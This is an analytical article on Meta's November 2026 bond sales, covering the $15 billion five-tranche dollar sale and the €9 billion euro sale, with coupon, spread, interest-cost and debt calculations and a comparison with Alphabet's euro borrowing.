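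This could make a noticeable difference for Hyperion. Discounted at 6%, the rent for the first four years is worth about $10.7 billion when the leases begin. Twenty years at the same rent would be worth about $35 billion. The gap for this one campus is nearly a quarter of Meta's 2025 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. IFR judged that the Moody's paper was unlikely to threaten Meta's rating immediately, because Meta had little debt and plenty of room for more. The paper was a greater threat to Oracle, which was then rated two steps above junk.

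## The $15 billion dollar sale of 3 November 2026

S&P changed Meta's outlook on a Friday night, and Meta opened its bond sale the following Tuesday. It planned to borrow at least $20 billion, about $15 billion in dollars and the rest in euros. It sold the euro bonds a day later. Meta had asked Citigroup and Morgan Stanley to arrange meetings with investors and gauge their interest, according to البيان's *«ميتا» تستهدف جمع 20 مليار دولار من إصدار سندات* (2026). The same two banks had led the April sale.

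The dollar notes had terms of 5, 7, 10, 20 and 30 years, as 钛媒体's *Meta拟通过美元债券发行募资150亿美元，跨境发债规模至少200亿美元* reported that morning. By about 9 a.m. in New York, the banks had told investors to expect a yield roughly 2.5 percentage points above Treasuries on the 30-year notes. Before 2 p.m., orders had reached as much as $58 billion, according to 东方财富网's *投资者对Meta美元债券发行提交的订单最高达580亿美元 此次发行规模预计至少为150亿美元* (2026). The banks eventually cut the spread on the 30-year notes to 2.2 points. Meta signed the underwriting agreement the same day and completed the sale on Thursday, 5 November, according to Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026).

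Meta had left room to borrow more than $15 billion if demand was strong, but it kept to the original amount. In October 2025 it sold $30 billion of notes after traders had talked of $29 billion earlier in the day, according to *Origination*, a market report on that sale.

### The five tranches

*Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* gives the size and coupon of the two shortest tranches, which leaves $8.5 billion for the other three. The table compares those two tranches with the April notes due in the same years. The April coupons come from BamSEC's *Meta Platforms Inc*, a list of the company's underwriting agreements.

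| Due | Size | Coupon in November | Coupon in April | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | $3.25bn | 5.85% | 4.55% | 1.30 |
| 2033 | $3.25bn | 6.25% | 4.875% | 1.375 |
| 2036 | part of $8.5bn | 6.5–6.6% (estimate) | 5.25% | – |
| 2046 | part of $8.5bn | about 7.4% (estimate) | 6.20% | – |
| 2056 | part of $8.5bn | about 7.5% (reported yield) | 6.30% | about 1.2 |

The 7.5% comes from DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026), an automatically generated news item, so it needs checking, but it looks about right. It implies a rise of 1.2 percentage points since April, close to the rises on the two shortest tranches, and the same item gives the correct figure for the 2031 notes. The estimates for 2036 and 2046 assume that those coupons rose by a similar amount. Meta usually sells its notes at very close to face value, so their coupons and yields are nearly the same.

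Meta borrowed for shorter periods than before. The five- and seven-year notes made up 43% of the sale, compared with 20% in April and 27% in October 2025. Meta also left out 40-year notes, which it had included in all five of its earlier bond sales.

Both sides had reasons to prefer shorter loans. Meta avoided paying an unusually wide spread for 40 years, and it can borrow again in 2031 and 2033 on whatever terms lenders then offer. Lenders who were unsure about Meta's AI spending could get their money back sooner and avoid most of the uncertainty about the 2040s and 2050s.

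The drawback for Meta is that it must repay the money sooner. Including notes from earlier sales, it now has $7.25 billion of dollar notes due in 2031 and $7 billion due in 2033. Both sums are small compared with the $115.8 billion of cash that its operations produced in 2025. But S&P expects capital expenditure to exceed cash from operations until at least 2028, so free cash flow would have to recover fairly soon afterwards for Meta to repay the 2031 notes without borrowing again.

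### About $1 billion a year in interest

The 2031 notes cost Meta $190 million a year in interest and the 2033 notes $203 million. The other three tranches cost about $605 million on the estimates above, which brings the total to roughly $1 billion a year. If the coupons on those tranches, which make up the remaining $8.5 billion, were between 6.25% and 7.5%, the total would still be between $0.92 billion and $1.03 billion.

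| Sale | Amount | Yearly interest | Average coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30bn | $1.54bn | 5.1% |
| April 2026 | $25bn | $1.43bn | 5.7% |
| November 2026 | $15bn | about $1.0bn | about 6.7% |

The average coupon rose by about 1.5 percentage points in a year even though Meta moved towards shorter notes, which have lower coupons. The increase was larger for notes of the same length.

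At April's coupons, Meta would have paid about $0.8 billion a year in interest on the same five tranches. Waiting until November therefore cost it about $190 million a year, including $42 million on the 2031 notes and $45 million on the 2033 notes. With the new notes, Meta pays about $5.3 billion a year in interest on its dollar bonds, equal to 6% of its 2025 operating income.

If Meta spends the whole $15 billion on servers that last five years, depreciation will come to $3 billion a year and interest to $1 billion. The servers must then bring in $4 billion a year, plus their running costs, for Meta to break even. The rise in coupons since April accounts for only about 5% of that $4 billion, so if Meta's managers thought the investment worthwhile at April's rates, they had little reason to change their minds at November's. If the servers became obsolete after four years instead of five,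 depreciation would rise by $750 million a year, far more than the increase in interest.

The comparison also shows that Meta gained by borrowing early. It raised $25 billion in April, before it needed the money, and had to pay interest on cash it had not yet spent. If its savings earned 1.5 percentage points less than the notes cost, holding the full $25 billion for six months cost about $190 million. Borrowing the same amount in November would have cost over $300 million more every year until the notes began to fall due. Meta could not have known in April that yields would rise, and it would have lost money by borrowing early if they had fallen.

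### Treasury yields and the spread

Part of the increase came from a rise in the US government's own borrowing costs, which had nothing to do with Meta. The Treasury yield at each sale is the bond's yield minus its spread.

The 30-year notes sold in November had a yield of 7.5% and a spread of 2.2 points, so the Treasury yield was about 5.3%. 金融界 reported that the spread was nearly 0.9 points wider than in April, so April's was about 1.3 points. April's notes had a coupon of 6.3%, which puts the Treasury yield then at about 5.0%.

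The US government sells no bonds longer than 30 years, so banks price both 30-year and 40-year corporate notes against the 30-year Treasury. In October 2025, Meta sold 40-year notes with a coupon of 5.75% and a spread of about 1.1 points, which puts the Treasury yield at about 4.65%. The 30-year notes in the same sale had a coupon of 5.625%, so their spread must have been about 1.0 point.

| 30-year notes | Yield | Treasury yield | Spread |
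|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5.6% | about 4.65% | about 1.0 points |
| April 2026 | 6.3% | about 5.0% | about 1.3 points |
| November 2026 | about 7.5% | about 5.3% | 2.2 points |

About three-quarters of the rise in Meta's borrowing costs since April came from a wider spread, as lenders wanted more interest for lending to companies like Meta. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the wider spread and a general rise in interest rates had contributed about equally.

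An extra 0.9 percentage points of interest costs Meta $9 million a year on every $1 billion of 30-year notes, or $270 million over the full term. Because most of those payments are many years away, they are worth about $106 million today at a discount rate of 7.5%.

The shorter notes may well have a different explanation. The premium for insuring Meta's debt for five years rose by 43 basis points between May and the end of October. If the spread on its five-year notes widened by as much, higher Treasury yields account for nearly 0.9 points of the 1.30-point rise. If it widened as much as the spread on the 30-year notes, they account for only 0.4 points. The actual figure is probably between the two, since doubts about a company's distant future usually affect its longest bonds most.

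Much of the widening happened before the sale. If Meta paid the average concession on AI-related bonds at the time, about 18 basis points, its existing 30-year notes already yielded about 2.0 percentage points more than Treasuries, and the sale added only the last 0.2.

Investors in Meta's earlier bonds had lost money as yields rose. At a yield of 7.5%, a $1,000 note from the 30-year tranche sold in April is worth about $860, and one from October 2025 about $780. (The market prices were probably slightly higher, because older notes don't carry the concession.) A buyer of the April 30-year note had lost about 14% of the price in six months and received about 3% in interest. The loss on April's five-year notes was only about 5%. Meta had not missed a payment or been downgraded, so the losses came entirely from the higher yields investors demanded. Fund managers who had taken these losses had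 good reason to ask for a higher yield in November, or to buy only the shorter notes.

### What the order book shows

Investors placed fewer orders than in Meta's earlier sales, but Meta also had less to sell.

| Sale | Amount | Peak orders | Orders for each $1 sold | Spread on 30-year notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $30bn | $125bn | $4.17 | about 1.0 points |
| April 2026 | $25bn | $96bn | $3.84 | about 1.3 points |
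| November 2026 | $15bn | $58bn | $3.87 | 2.2 points |

The banks choose the spread at which they open the order book, and they set it higher when lenders become more reluctant. The ratio can therefore stay steady even when demand falls.

Suppose that in April investors wanted $25 billion of notes at a spread of 1.3 points. By November the same investors might want only $8 billion at 1.3 points but $15 billion at 2.2. Meta would sell everything it offered on both occasions, although demand at any given spread had fallen by a great deal. (The $8 billion is invented, since no one published how much Meta could have sold in November at the old spread.)

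The ratio of peak orders to the amount on offer in November was also about average for big US technology companies' bond sales in 2026, 金融界 reported. This fits the idea that banks set the price guidance and size of each sale to draw orders of about four times the amount on offer. A ratio near four would then reflect how banks run a sale more than how investors feel about the borrower. A ratio of two would have been worrying because it would have meant that the banks had misjudged lenders' demand.

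The order book shows that Meta was in little danger of failing to sell its notes. Even if two-thirds of the orders were padding, the remaining $19 billion would have covered the sale. Meta's difficulty was the interest rate it had to pay to borrow the $15 billion.

The banks stopped cutting the spread after lowering it by 0.3 points, even though orders had peaked at nearly four times the amount on sale. If those orders had been firm at any spread, the banks could have saved Meta a good deal more. They presumably expected many investors to leave if the spread fell much below 2.2 points. They may also have wanted the notes to trade well afterwards, since Meta had euro notes to sell the next day and was likely to need the same investors again in 2027.

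Selling only $15 billion probably helped too. A larger sale would have meant accepting orders from investors with higher minimum spreads, and because every buyer of a tranche gets the same terms, Meta would have had to pay the higher spread to all of them. If selling another $5 billion had raised the average spread by 0.1 points, Meta would have paid an extra $20 million a year on the full $20 billion. Of that, $15 million would have been on the first $15 billion, so the last $5 billion would in effect have cost 0.3 points more than its stated coupon.

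### What Meta will do with the money

News reports described the sale as a way to pay for AI. Meta tends to commit to less in its own documents. A week before the bond sale, it said it would use the money from its new preferred shares for "general corporate purposes", the phrase it had also used for its notes in August 2024. *Meta Platforms $8.5 billion senior notes offering*, by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on the 2023 sale, shows that the phrase can cover share buybacks as well as capital expenditure. A memo from one of the lead banks on the euro notes was more specific, saying that the money would help finance AI infrastructure, Rijo wrote, citing Reuters.

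As with Meta's earlier bond sales, nobody can trace the money to particular purchases once it mixes with advertising revenue, so it is more useful to work out what Meta would have lacked without the loan.

Without the bond sale, Meta would have been short of very little cash for the rest of 2026. Its own forecasts imply that capital expenditure will exceed cash from operations by $5 billion to $18 billion in the fourth quarter, but it had just raised $12.5 billion from preferred shares and also had large savings. The bond money is therefore mostly for 2027, when S&P expects a shortfall of $71 billion, a rate that would use up $15 billion in about eleven weeks.

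AI spending is the main reason for the shortfall, so the headlines are right in that sense. But Meta has not promised lenders that it will spend the money on data centres. If the notes use wording as broad as Meta's usual terms, holders would have no grounds for complaint if it cut its AI budget in 2027 and bought back shares instead. They might not mind a smaller AI budget, but they would prefer Meta to keep the cash it saved.

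### What protects the lenders

Meta has sold its dollar notes under a master contract, or indenture, that it signed in August 2022 with U.S. Bank Trust Company, the trustee, which acts for all the noteholders together. Each sale adds a supplement with the terms of the new notes. The supplement for the April 2026 notes was the fifth, so the November sale presumably added a sixth.

The contract doesn't limit Meta's borrowing or require it to maintain any financial ratios, as Meta warned buyers in 2024, so lenders have few ways to influence how it runs its business. Their main protection is the right to be paid. US law generally prevents a majority of holders from reducing the interest or principal on a registered note, or delaying its payment, without the consent of each holder affected. If a company stops paying, the trustee or a large enough group of holders can usually demand immediate repayment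 of the whole debt. A holder who merely thinks Meta is spending too much can only sell the notes.

Later borrowing can also weaken an existing lender's position. Meta's debt was $83.67 billion at the end of September, and the dollar notes raised it to $98.67 billion. If Meta failed many years from now with $60 billion of assets left for its noteholders and no other creditors, each holder would recover 72 cents on the dollar with $83.67 billion of claims, but 61 cents with $98.67 billion. The second figure would be higher if whatever Meta bought with the new $15 billion still had value, as a building might but a chip bought in 2026 would not.

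Moody's rated the new notes Aa3 partly because it expected Meta to maintain positive net cash, meaning more cash and securities than debt. Borrowing does not change net cash until Meta spends the money.

Whether Meta can meet this expectation depends largely on its share plan. At the end of March, its cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by about $22.5 billion. Free cash flow over the next two quarters was about minus $1.3 billion, leaving roughly $21 billion. S&P's forecasts imply a shortfall of about $92 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2027. The preferred shares and the forward sale together bring in $37.4 billion.

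$21 billion + $37.4 billion − $92 billion = about −$34 billion

Meta would therefore have to raise at least $34 billion of the planned $60 billion from its new Class C shares to keep its net cash positive until the end of 2027, and more to cover dividends and any buybacks. Moody's may expect Meta to spend less than S&P expects. Meta could also postpone some of its purchases. But the notes don't oblige Meta to sell more shares or restrain its spending, so lenders depend on its willingness to do so.

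### Repaying early

If lenders become less worried about AI, Meta will want to replace its 7.5% notes with cheaper ones. Borrowers with high ratings can usually repay their notes at any time under a make-whole call, but at a price that removes most of the benefit. The company pays the higher of the face value and the present value of the remaining interest and principal, discounted at the current Treasury yield plus a small fixed margin. Because that margin is much smaller than the original spread, the discount rate is low and the price is high.

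Suppose Meta wants to repay its 30-year notes in 2036, with 20 years left. Treasury yields are still 5.3%, but the spread on Meta's debt has fallen from 2.2 points to 1.0, so the company could borrow at 6.3%. If the margin is 0.35 points, Meta must discount the remaining payments at 5.65%.

| For each $1,000 of 7.5% notes | Discount rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 6.3% | about $1,134 |
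| Make-whole price | 5.65% | about $1,218 |

To repay early, Meta would have to pay $1,218 to escape payments it could match for $1,134, a loss of $84 on every $1,000. A company generally uses such a call only when it has another reason to retire the debt, such as a merger, that matters more than the cost. Such notes also tend to let the company repay at face value near the end, often in the last six months of a 30-year term.

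Meta has probably committed itself to paying November's spread on the 30-year notes until 2056, even if lenders' opinion of it improves. That makes the long notes more attractive to investors who think the market is too pessimistic about Meta, because they would keep the high coupon or receive a large premium for giving it up. It also makes the shorter notes more valuable to Meta, which can replace them in 2031 and 2033 without paying a premium, at the risk that lenders will then demand an even higher spread.

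Meta could instead buy back its older notes, which became cheaper as yields rose. A 30-year note from October 2025 costs about $780 per $1,000 of face value at November's yields, so Meta could cancel $1 billion of debt for $780 million. But if Meta borrowed the $780 million at 7.5%, its annual interest on this debt would rise from $56.25 million to $58.5 million.

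## The euro sale of 4 November and the weeks after

On 4 November, the day after the dollar sale, Meta sold €9 billion of senior notes, its first bonds in euros. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley ran the sale. Meta received the money on 12 November, and Rijo puts the sum at €8.96 billion after the banks' fee.

| Due | Size | Coupon | Spread over mid-swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | €1.75bn | 4.300% | 103 basis points |
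| 2033 | €1.25bn | 4.650% | 135 basis points |
| 2035 | €1.00bn | 4.900% | – |
| 2038 | €1.75bn | 5.400% | – |
| 2044 | €1.75bn | 6.050% | 263 basis points |
| 2065 | €1.50bn | 6.400% | 333 basis points |

The six tranches cost Meta about €479 million a year in interest. Interest over their full life totals roughly €7.8 billion. Nearly half of that is on the 2065 notes, which pay €96 million a year for more than 38 years.

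Meta sold a 38-year note in euros, although it had just avoided borrowing for longer than 30 years in dollars. More than half of the money it raised in euros is due in 2038 or later. The most likely explanation is a difference in buyers. European insurers and pension funds owe payments decades from now, and few companies sell them bonds with such long maturities. Meta still had to offer a wide spread to sell the 2065 notes.

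### Record orders at a high price

Investors ordered €53 billion of the notes, almost six times the amount on sale. The previous record for orders in a European corporate bond sale was €31 billion, which the brewer AB InBev set in 2016.

*Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Alphabet had sold €6 billion of euro bonds two days earlier and drawn just over €17 billion of orders, less than three times the amount on sale. Alphabet still borrowed more cheaply than Meta. Meta's order book was so large mainly because its notes paid a high yield for their rating. Alex Temple, a bond manager at Allspring Global Investments, called the notes very cheap for that rating and hard to turn down, but he remained cautious because of the financing needed the following year (东方财富网, *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录*, 2026).

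The banks had opened with price guidance of about 140 basis points on the shortest notes and about 370 on the longest, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026). They then cut both by about 37 basis points. If they cut the other four tranches by as much, the orders saved Meta about €33 million a year in interest compared with the first guidance.

### How much more Meta paid than Alphabet

Banks measure spreads on euro bonds against swap rates. Dollar spreads are measured against US Treasury bonds, but the euro area has no single equivalent because each government pays its own rate to borrow. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate for a set number of years and the other pays a short-term rate that resets every few months. Banks quote a fixed rate they will pay and a slightly higher one they will receive, and the midpoint is called the mid-swap rate. It roughly measures what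 the market expects short-term rates to average over the life of the swap.

Meta's 2044 notes paid 263 basis points over mid-swaps, and Alphabet's 2045 bonds paid 185. Across the five pairs of similar maturity, Ehsan found that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide. (Bloomberg's overall figure was about 1.4 times, while 东方财富网 gave 1.5.) Meta's yields, however, were only 1.07 to 1.14 times as high, because both companies pay the same benchmark rate underneath the spread. If b is the mid-swap rate, the two ratios are

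ratio of spreads = Meta's spread / Alphabet's spread

ratio of yields = (b + Meta's spread) / (b + Alphabet's spread)

| | Meta, due 2044 | Alphabet, due 2045 | Meta / Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-swap rate | about 3.4% | about 3.4% | 1.0 |
| Spread | 2.63% | 1.85% | 1.42 |
| Yield | about 6.05% | about 5.3% | about 1.14 |

The higher the benchmark, the closer the ratio of yields comes to 1. If mid-swap rates were zero, the two ratios would be equal.

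The ratio of spreads better shows how lenders compare the two companies because it leaves out interest that any borrower would pay. Meta's yields were 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points higher than Alphabet's on the five tranches that have an Alphabet equivalent. The difference comes to nearly €40 million a year, about a tenth of the interest on those tranches.

Ehsan read the wide gap on the 2044 notes as a sign that lenders charge most for the years when returns on AI are hardest to forecast. The gap between Meta's and Alphabet's spreads did grow with the length of the loan, from 45 basis points at six years to 78 at about 18. But lenders charged both companies much more for longer loans. Meta's spread was 1.5 times Alphabet's at six years and 1.42 times at about 18, so in relative terms lenders did not single Meta out more as the loans got longer.

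### Why lenders preferred Alphabet

Moody's rates Alphabet Aa2, one step above Meta, and S&P rates it AA+, two steps above, both with stable outlooks. These higher ratings explain some of the gap, but a difference of one or two steps at this level usually moves a spread by much less than 45 basis points. Amazon, which Moody's rates below Meta, also borrowed more cheaply than Meta in the autumn.

Alphabet also had negative free cash flow, so lenders may care more about each company's prospects than its current cash flow. S&P expects Meta's shortfall to more than triple in 2027, and Meta has no cloud business like Alphabet's.

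Meta's newness to the euro market probably does not explain why it paid more than its rivals. A first sale in a new currency can cost slightly more because some fund managers have never studied the borrower, but Meta is well known, and it also paid much more than its rivals in dollars, where it had been selling bonds for four years. Being new may even have helped. The research firm CreditSights pointed out that the sale let euro investors spread their technology holdings across more companies. For example, a fund already close to its limit on Alphabet could still buy Meta.

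The two-day gap between the sales probably mattered even less. Spreads exclude movements in the benchmark, and technology shares fell sharply that week after Meta had set its terms. But Meta sold last, and investors who had just bought €6 billion of Alphabet's bonds may have wanted a few more basis points to buy again so soon.

None of these accounts for most of the gap. The remaining explanation is doubt about how much Meta will earn from AI and how much more it will borrow first. That doubt had already widened Meta's dollar spreads. CreditSights advised investors to hold back some money because it expects technology companies to sell more bonds over the next few years, possibly at better prices for buyers.

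### Why a 4.3% euro coupon is not cheap

Meta's euro notes due in 2031 have a coupon of 4.30%, against 5.85% on the dollar notes due in the same year. For notes due in 2033, the coupons are 4.65% in euros and 6.25% in dollars. Meta appears to have saved more than 1.5 percentage points by borrowing in Europe.

Most of that difference comes from the currencies. Nearly all borrowers pay lower interest rates in euros than in dollars, but the price of future euros offsets this. A bank that agrees today to sell euros in 2031 charges more dollars for each one than for euros delivered today, by about as much as the interest gap adds up to over the period. Otherwise, anyone could borrow in euros, lend in dollars, fix the exchange rate for repayment in advance and keep the difference without risk.

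A company that has borrowed euros but wants dollars can use a cross-currency swap. Suppose Meta sells €1 billion of five-year notes with a 4.3% coupon when a euro costs $1.12, close to the rate in early November. It then agrees to a swap with a bank in which it pays 6.0% interest in dollars.

| | With the noteholders | With the bank |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Meta receives €1bn | Meta pays €1bn and receives $1.12bn |
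| Each year | Meta pays €43m | Meta receives €43m and pays $67.2m |
| After five years | Meta repays €1bn | Meta receives €1bn and pays $1.12bn |

The euro payments cancel out, and Meta is left with a loan of $1.12 billion at 6.0%. Changes in the euro's value no longer affect Meta, as long as the bank can pay. Borrowing the same dollars directly at 5.85% would have cost $65.5 million a year, so the euro route is slightly more expensive in this example.

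The 6.0% is a reasonable assumption. Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported that the euro notes cost Meta about 15 to 20 basis points more than its dollar notes at short and medium maturities, and nearly 100 more at long maturities. It must have been comparing spreads, or costs after conversion into dollars, because the euro coupons are lower.

Without a swap, Meta would pay €43 million a year, or $48 million at $1.12, and would gain if the euro stayed where it was. It would lose if the euro rose enough. The break-even rise g solves

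1.043 × (1 + g) = 1.0585

which gives about 1.5% a year. If the euro climbed steadily at that pace it would reach about $1.21 after five years, and the euro notes would have cost Meta as much as dollar ones. The euro has often moved further than that in a single year.

Neither Ehsan nor 东方财富网 mentions a hedge, and whether Meta arranged one is unclear. It may not need to hedge everything. Meta sells advertising in Europe and can pay euro interest out of euro revenue, so a stronger euro would raise its income along with its interest bill. The currency risk is larger on the principal, particularly in a year such as 2031 or 2044, when €1.75 billion falls due at once.

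### Why sell euros at all?

Euro debt may have cost Meta more than dollar debt, but selling more dollar bonds instead would have raised the interest on the first $15 billion too.

By a rough calculation, euros were the cheaper choice if selling the same amount in dollars would have raised the spread on the whole $25.1 billion by more than 0.13 percentage points. This assumes that the euro notes cost 0.175 points more than dollar ones, except for the 2065 notes, which cost a full point more. The average extra cost is then about 0.3 points, or $32 million a year on the $10.1 billion that Meta raised in euros. Spreads were so sensitive to new bonds that week that a 0.13-point rise is easy to believe, though nobody can check it.

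Meta also gained lenders it may need again. A European fund that has already studied Meta can more readily buy the company's next euro notes. The €100,000 minimum purchase shows that Meta was aiming at such institutions, not small savers.

### Nearly $109 billion of debt

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt at 30 September | $83.67bn |
| Dollar notes, completed 5 November | $15.0bn |
| Euro notes, completed 12 November | about $10.1bn |
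| Total | about $108.8bn |

Meta's total debt has grown by about 85% from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025. Excluding leases and without subtracting cash, the debt is now about 1.07 times Meta's 2025 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, up from a little under 0.6 times at the end of 2025. If Meta has not hedged the euro notes, a 10% rise in the euro against the dollar would add about $1 billion to the total.

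Meta pays about $540 million a year in interest on the euro notes. Interest on the euro notes and the dollar bonds together is about $5.8 billion a year, equal to 7% of Meta's 2025 operating income.

The two sales leave Meta with plenty of cash for some time. It had roughly $105 billion of cash and securities at the end of September, judging by its debt and its free cash flow since March. The preferred shares, the forward sale of ordinary shares and the two bond sales add $62.5 billion, though Meta may not receive the money from the forward sale until November 2027. S&P's forecasts imply a shortfall of about $92 billion by the end of 2027.

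$105 billion + $62.5 billion − $92 billion = about $75 billion

Meta would pay dividends, and the taxes due when employees receive shares, out of that. Even so, it could probably get through 2027 without selling another bond if it were willing to draw down its savings and S&P's forecast proved about right.

Lenders have little reason to count on it, because Meta tends to borrow early and gives little notice. After the October results, its finance chief told analysts that the company had no specific financing plans to announce, as Rijo noted. Within two weeks Meta had sold ordinary shares, preferred shares, dollar bonds and euro bonds. The statement may have been accurate, since companies seldom announce a sale before they are ready to launch it.

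### A fall in shares, then wider spreads

The timing turned out well for Meta. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, the day Meta completed the dollar sale. That left the index nearly 12% below its record close of 6 October. Nvidia fell 9% and AMD, a rival chipmaker, fell 17%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

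Investors were reacting to the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections of 3 November, which they feared would bring closer scrutiny of AI and delays to data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall in tech stocks to voters' rejection of data centres two days before.

The news was less clearly bad for bondholders than for the chipmakers' shareholders. If Meta built fewer data centres, it would need to borrow less and would sell fewer new notes to compete with those bondholders already held. But delays could hold back the revenue Meta expects from AI.

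The buyers of the euro notes agreed on a price on 4 November and were committed to paying it on 12 November, whatever happened in between. That day, the newsletter Daily Chartbook ran the headline *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026). The headline is about the whole group, so Meta's notes may have done better or worse.

The 2031 euro notes have a duration of about 3.8 and the 2065 notes about 14. If spreads had gone back up by the 37 basis points that the banks took off during the sale, the 2031 notes would have lost about 1.4% of their value and the 2065 notes about 5%, which is most of a year's interest on the 2065 notes.

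The wider corporate bond market did much better. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points on 30 November, compared with about 89 on Goldman's measure on 4 November. Some of that difference may come from different indices, but there was no sign that heavy borrowing for AI had raised borrowing costs for companies in general. Brill also said investment-grade yields were near their 80th percentile for the past decade, which attracts buyers who care more about total income than about the spread.

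Investors had become choosier about AI debt in particular. Brill wrote that they increasingly wanted earlier repayment of principal, completed projects over ones still being built, stronger leases and more collateral. Meta's senior notes offer none of these, so the demands mostly affect project financings like Hyperion. If those deals become harder to arrange, Meta may have to put more of its building costs on its own balance sheet and sell more ordinary bonds to pay for them.

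### What comes next for the rating and the shares

S&P rated the euro notes AA- with a negative outlook. Moody's rated them Aa3 with a stable outlook, so it did not follow S&P's change of 30 October. Meta published its 2026 capital expenditure forecast in January of that year. If it publishes its 2027 forecast in January 2027, the agencies will be able to replace their own estimates with the company's figures.

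Meta will create its new non-voting Class C shares at about the same time, on 19 January 2027, according to its *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg holding companies with 56.1% of the votes have already consented. Shareholders will get one Class C share for every share they own. Much as in a two-for-one split, the number of shares will double and each should be worth about half as much.

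At half of Meta's closing price of $630 on 4 November, the possible $60 billion sale of Class C shares would therefore require about 190 million shares, twice as many as at the full price. That would still increase the roughly 5.2 billion shares that will then exist by about 3.7%.
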